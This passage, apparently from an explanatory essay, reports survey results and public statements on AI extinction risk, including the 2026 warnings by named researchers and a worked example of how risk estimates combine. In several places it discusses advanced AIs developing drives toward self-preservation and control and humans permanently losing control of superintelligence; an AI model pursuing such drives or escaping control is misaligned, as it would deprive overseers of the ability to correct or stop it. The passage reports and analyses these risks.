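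The three groups disagreed much more about whether people exaggerate these risks. On a scale from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.6 on the statement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. Safety researchers also rejected the idea that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 1.3, while the other two groups were near the middle. The groups were closer on whether advanced AIs will develop drives toward self-preservation and control, with averages of 3.7, 3.4 and 3.4.

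Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came through a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their averages are rough. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Among respondents, 63% knew little more than the name, if that, of instrumental convergence, which Yudkowsky takes for granted in his list. The least concerned respondents also knew the least about such ideas. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would be a good place to start. This would help if learning the arguments makes people worried, but less so if people study them because they are already worried. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

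Support for slowing down seems to extend beyond safety specialists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

### The warnings of September 2026

Estimates of extinction risk from AI that researchers had discussed among themselves for years reached a much larger audience in September 2026. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to the risk surged after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly supported him. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction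 within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years, so it is a stronger claim than an equal figure for extinction or disempowerment by 2100. He was describing future risk, and Maxwell (2026) notes in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that he considered current risks low. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction.

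Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people assume such a number is an expert estimate when they hear it from a senior scientist. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason to distrust the precision of every figure in the debate, including MIRI's 90% and any estimate close to zero. But companies and governments still have to decide whether to continue, and a researcher who says only that the risk is "serious" leaves them guessing whether that means 1% or 50%.

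The most striking change came from Christiano, Yudkowsky's main critic in 2022. In the same week, he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to Axios, he also wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die.

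That is close to the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which also depends on a condition about techniques. The two sides can agree on what would happen if that condition were met and still disagree about how likely it is to be met. Suppose two researchers both see an 80% chance of permanently losing control of a superintelligence built without much better alignment. If one thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody will build it that way and the other thinks there is a 95% chance, their estimates of disaster by this route are 16% and 76%. The difference comes from their forecasts of how fast research will progress and what companies and governments will do, and expertise in alignment helps with only part of that forecasting.
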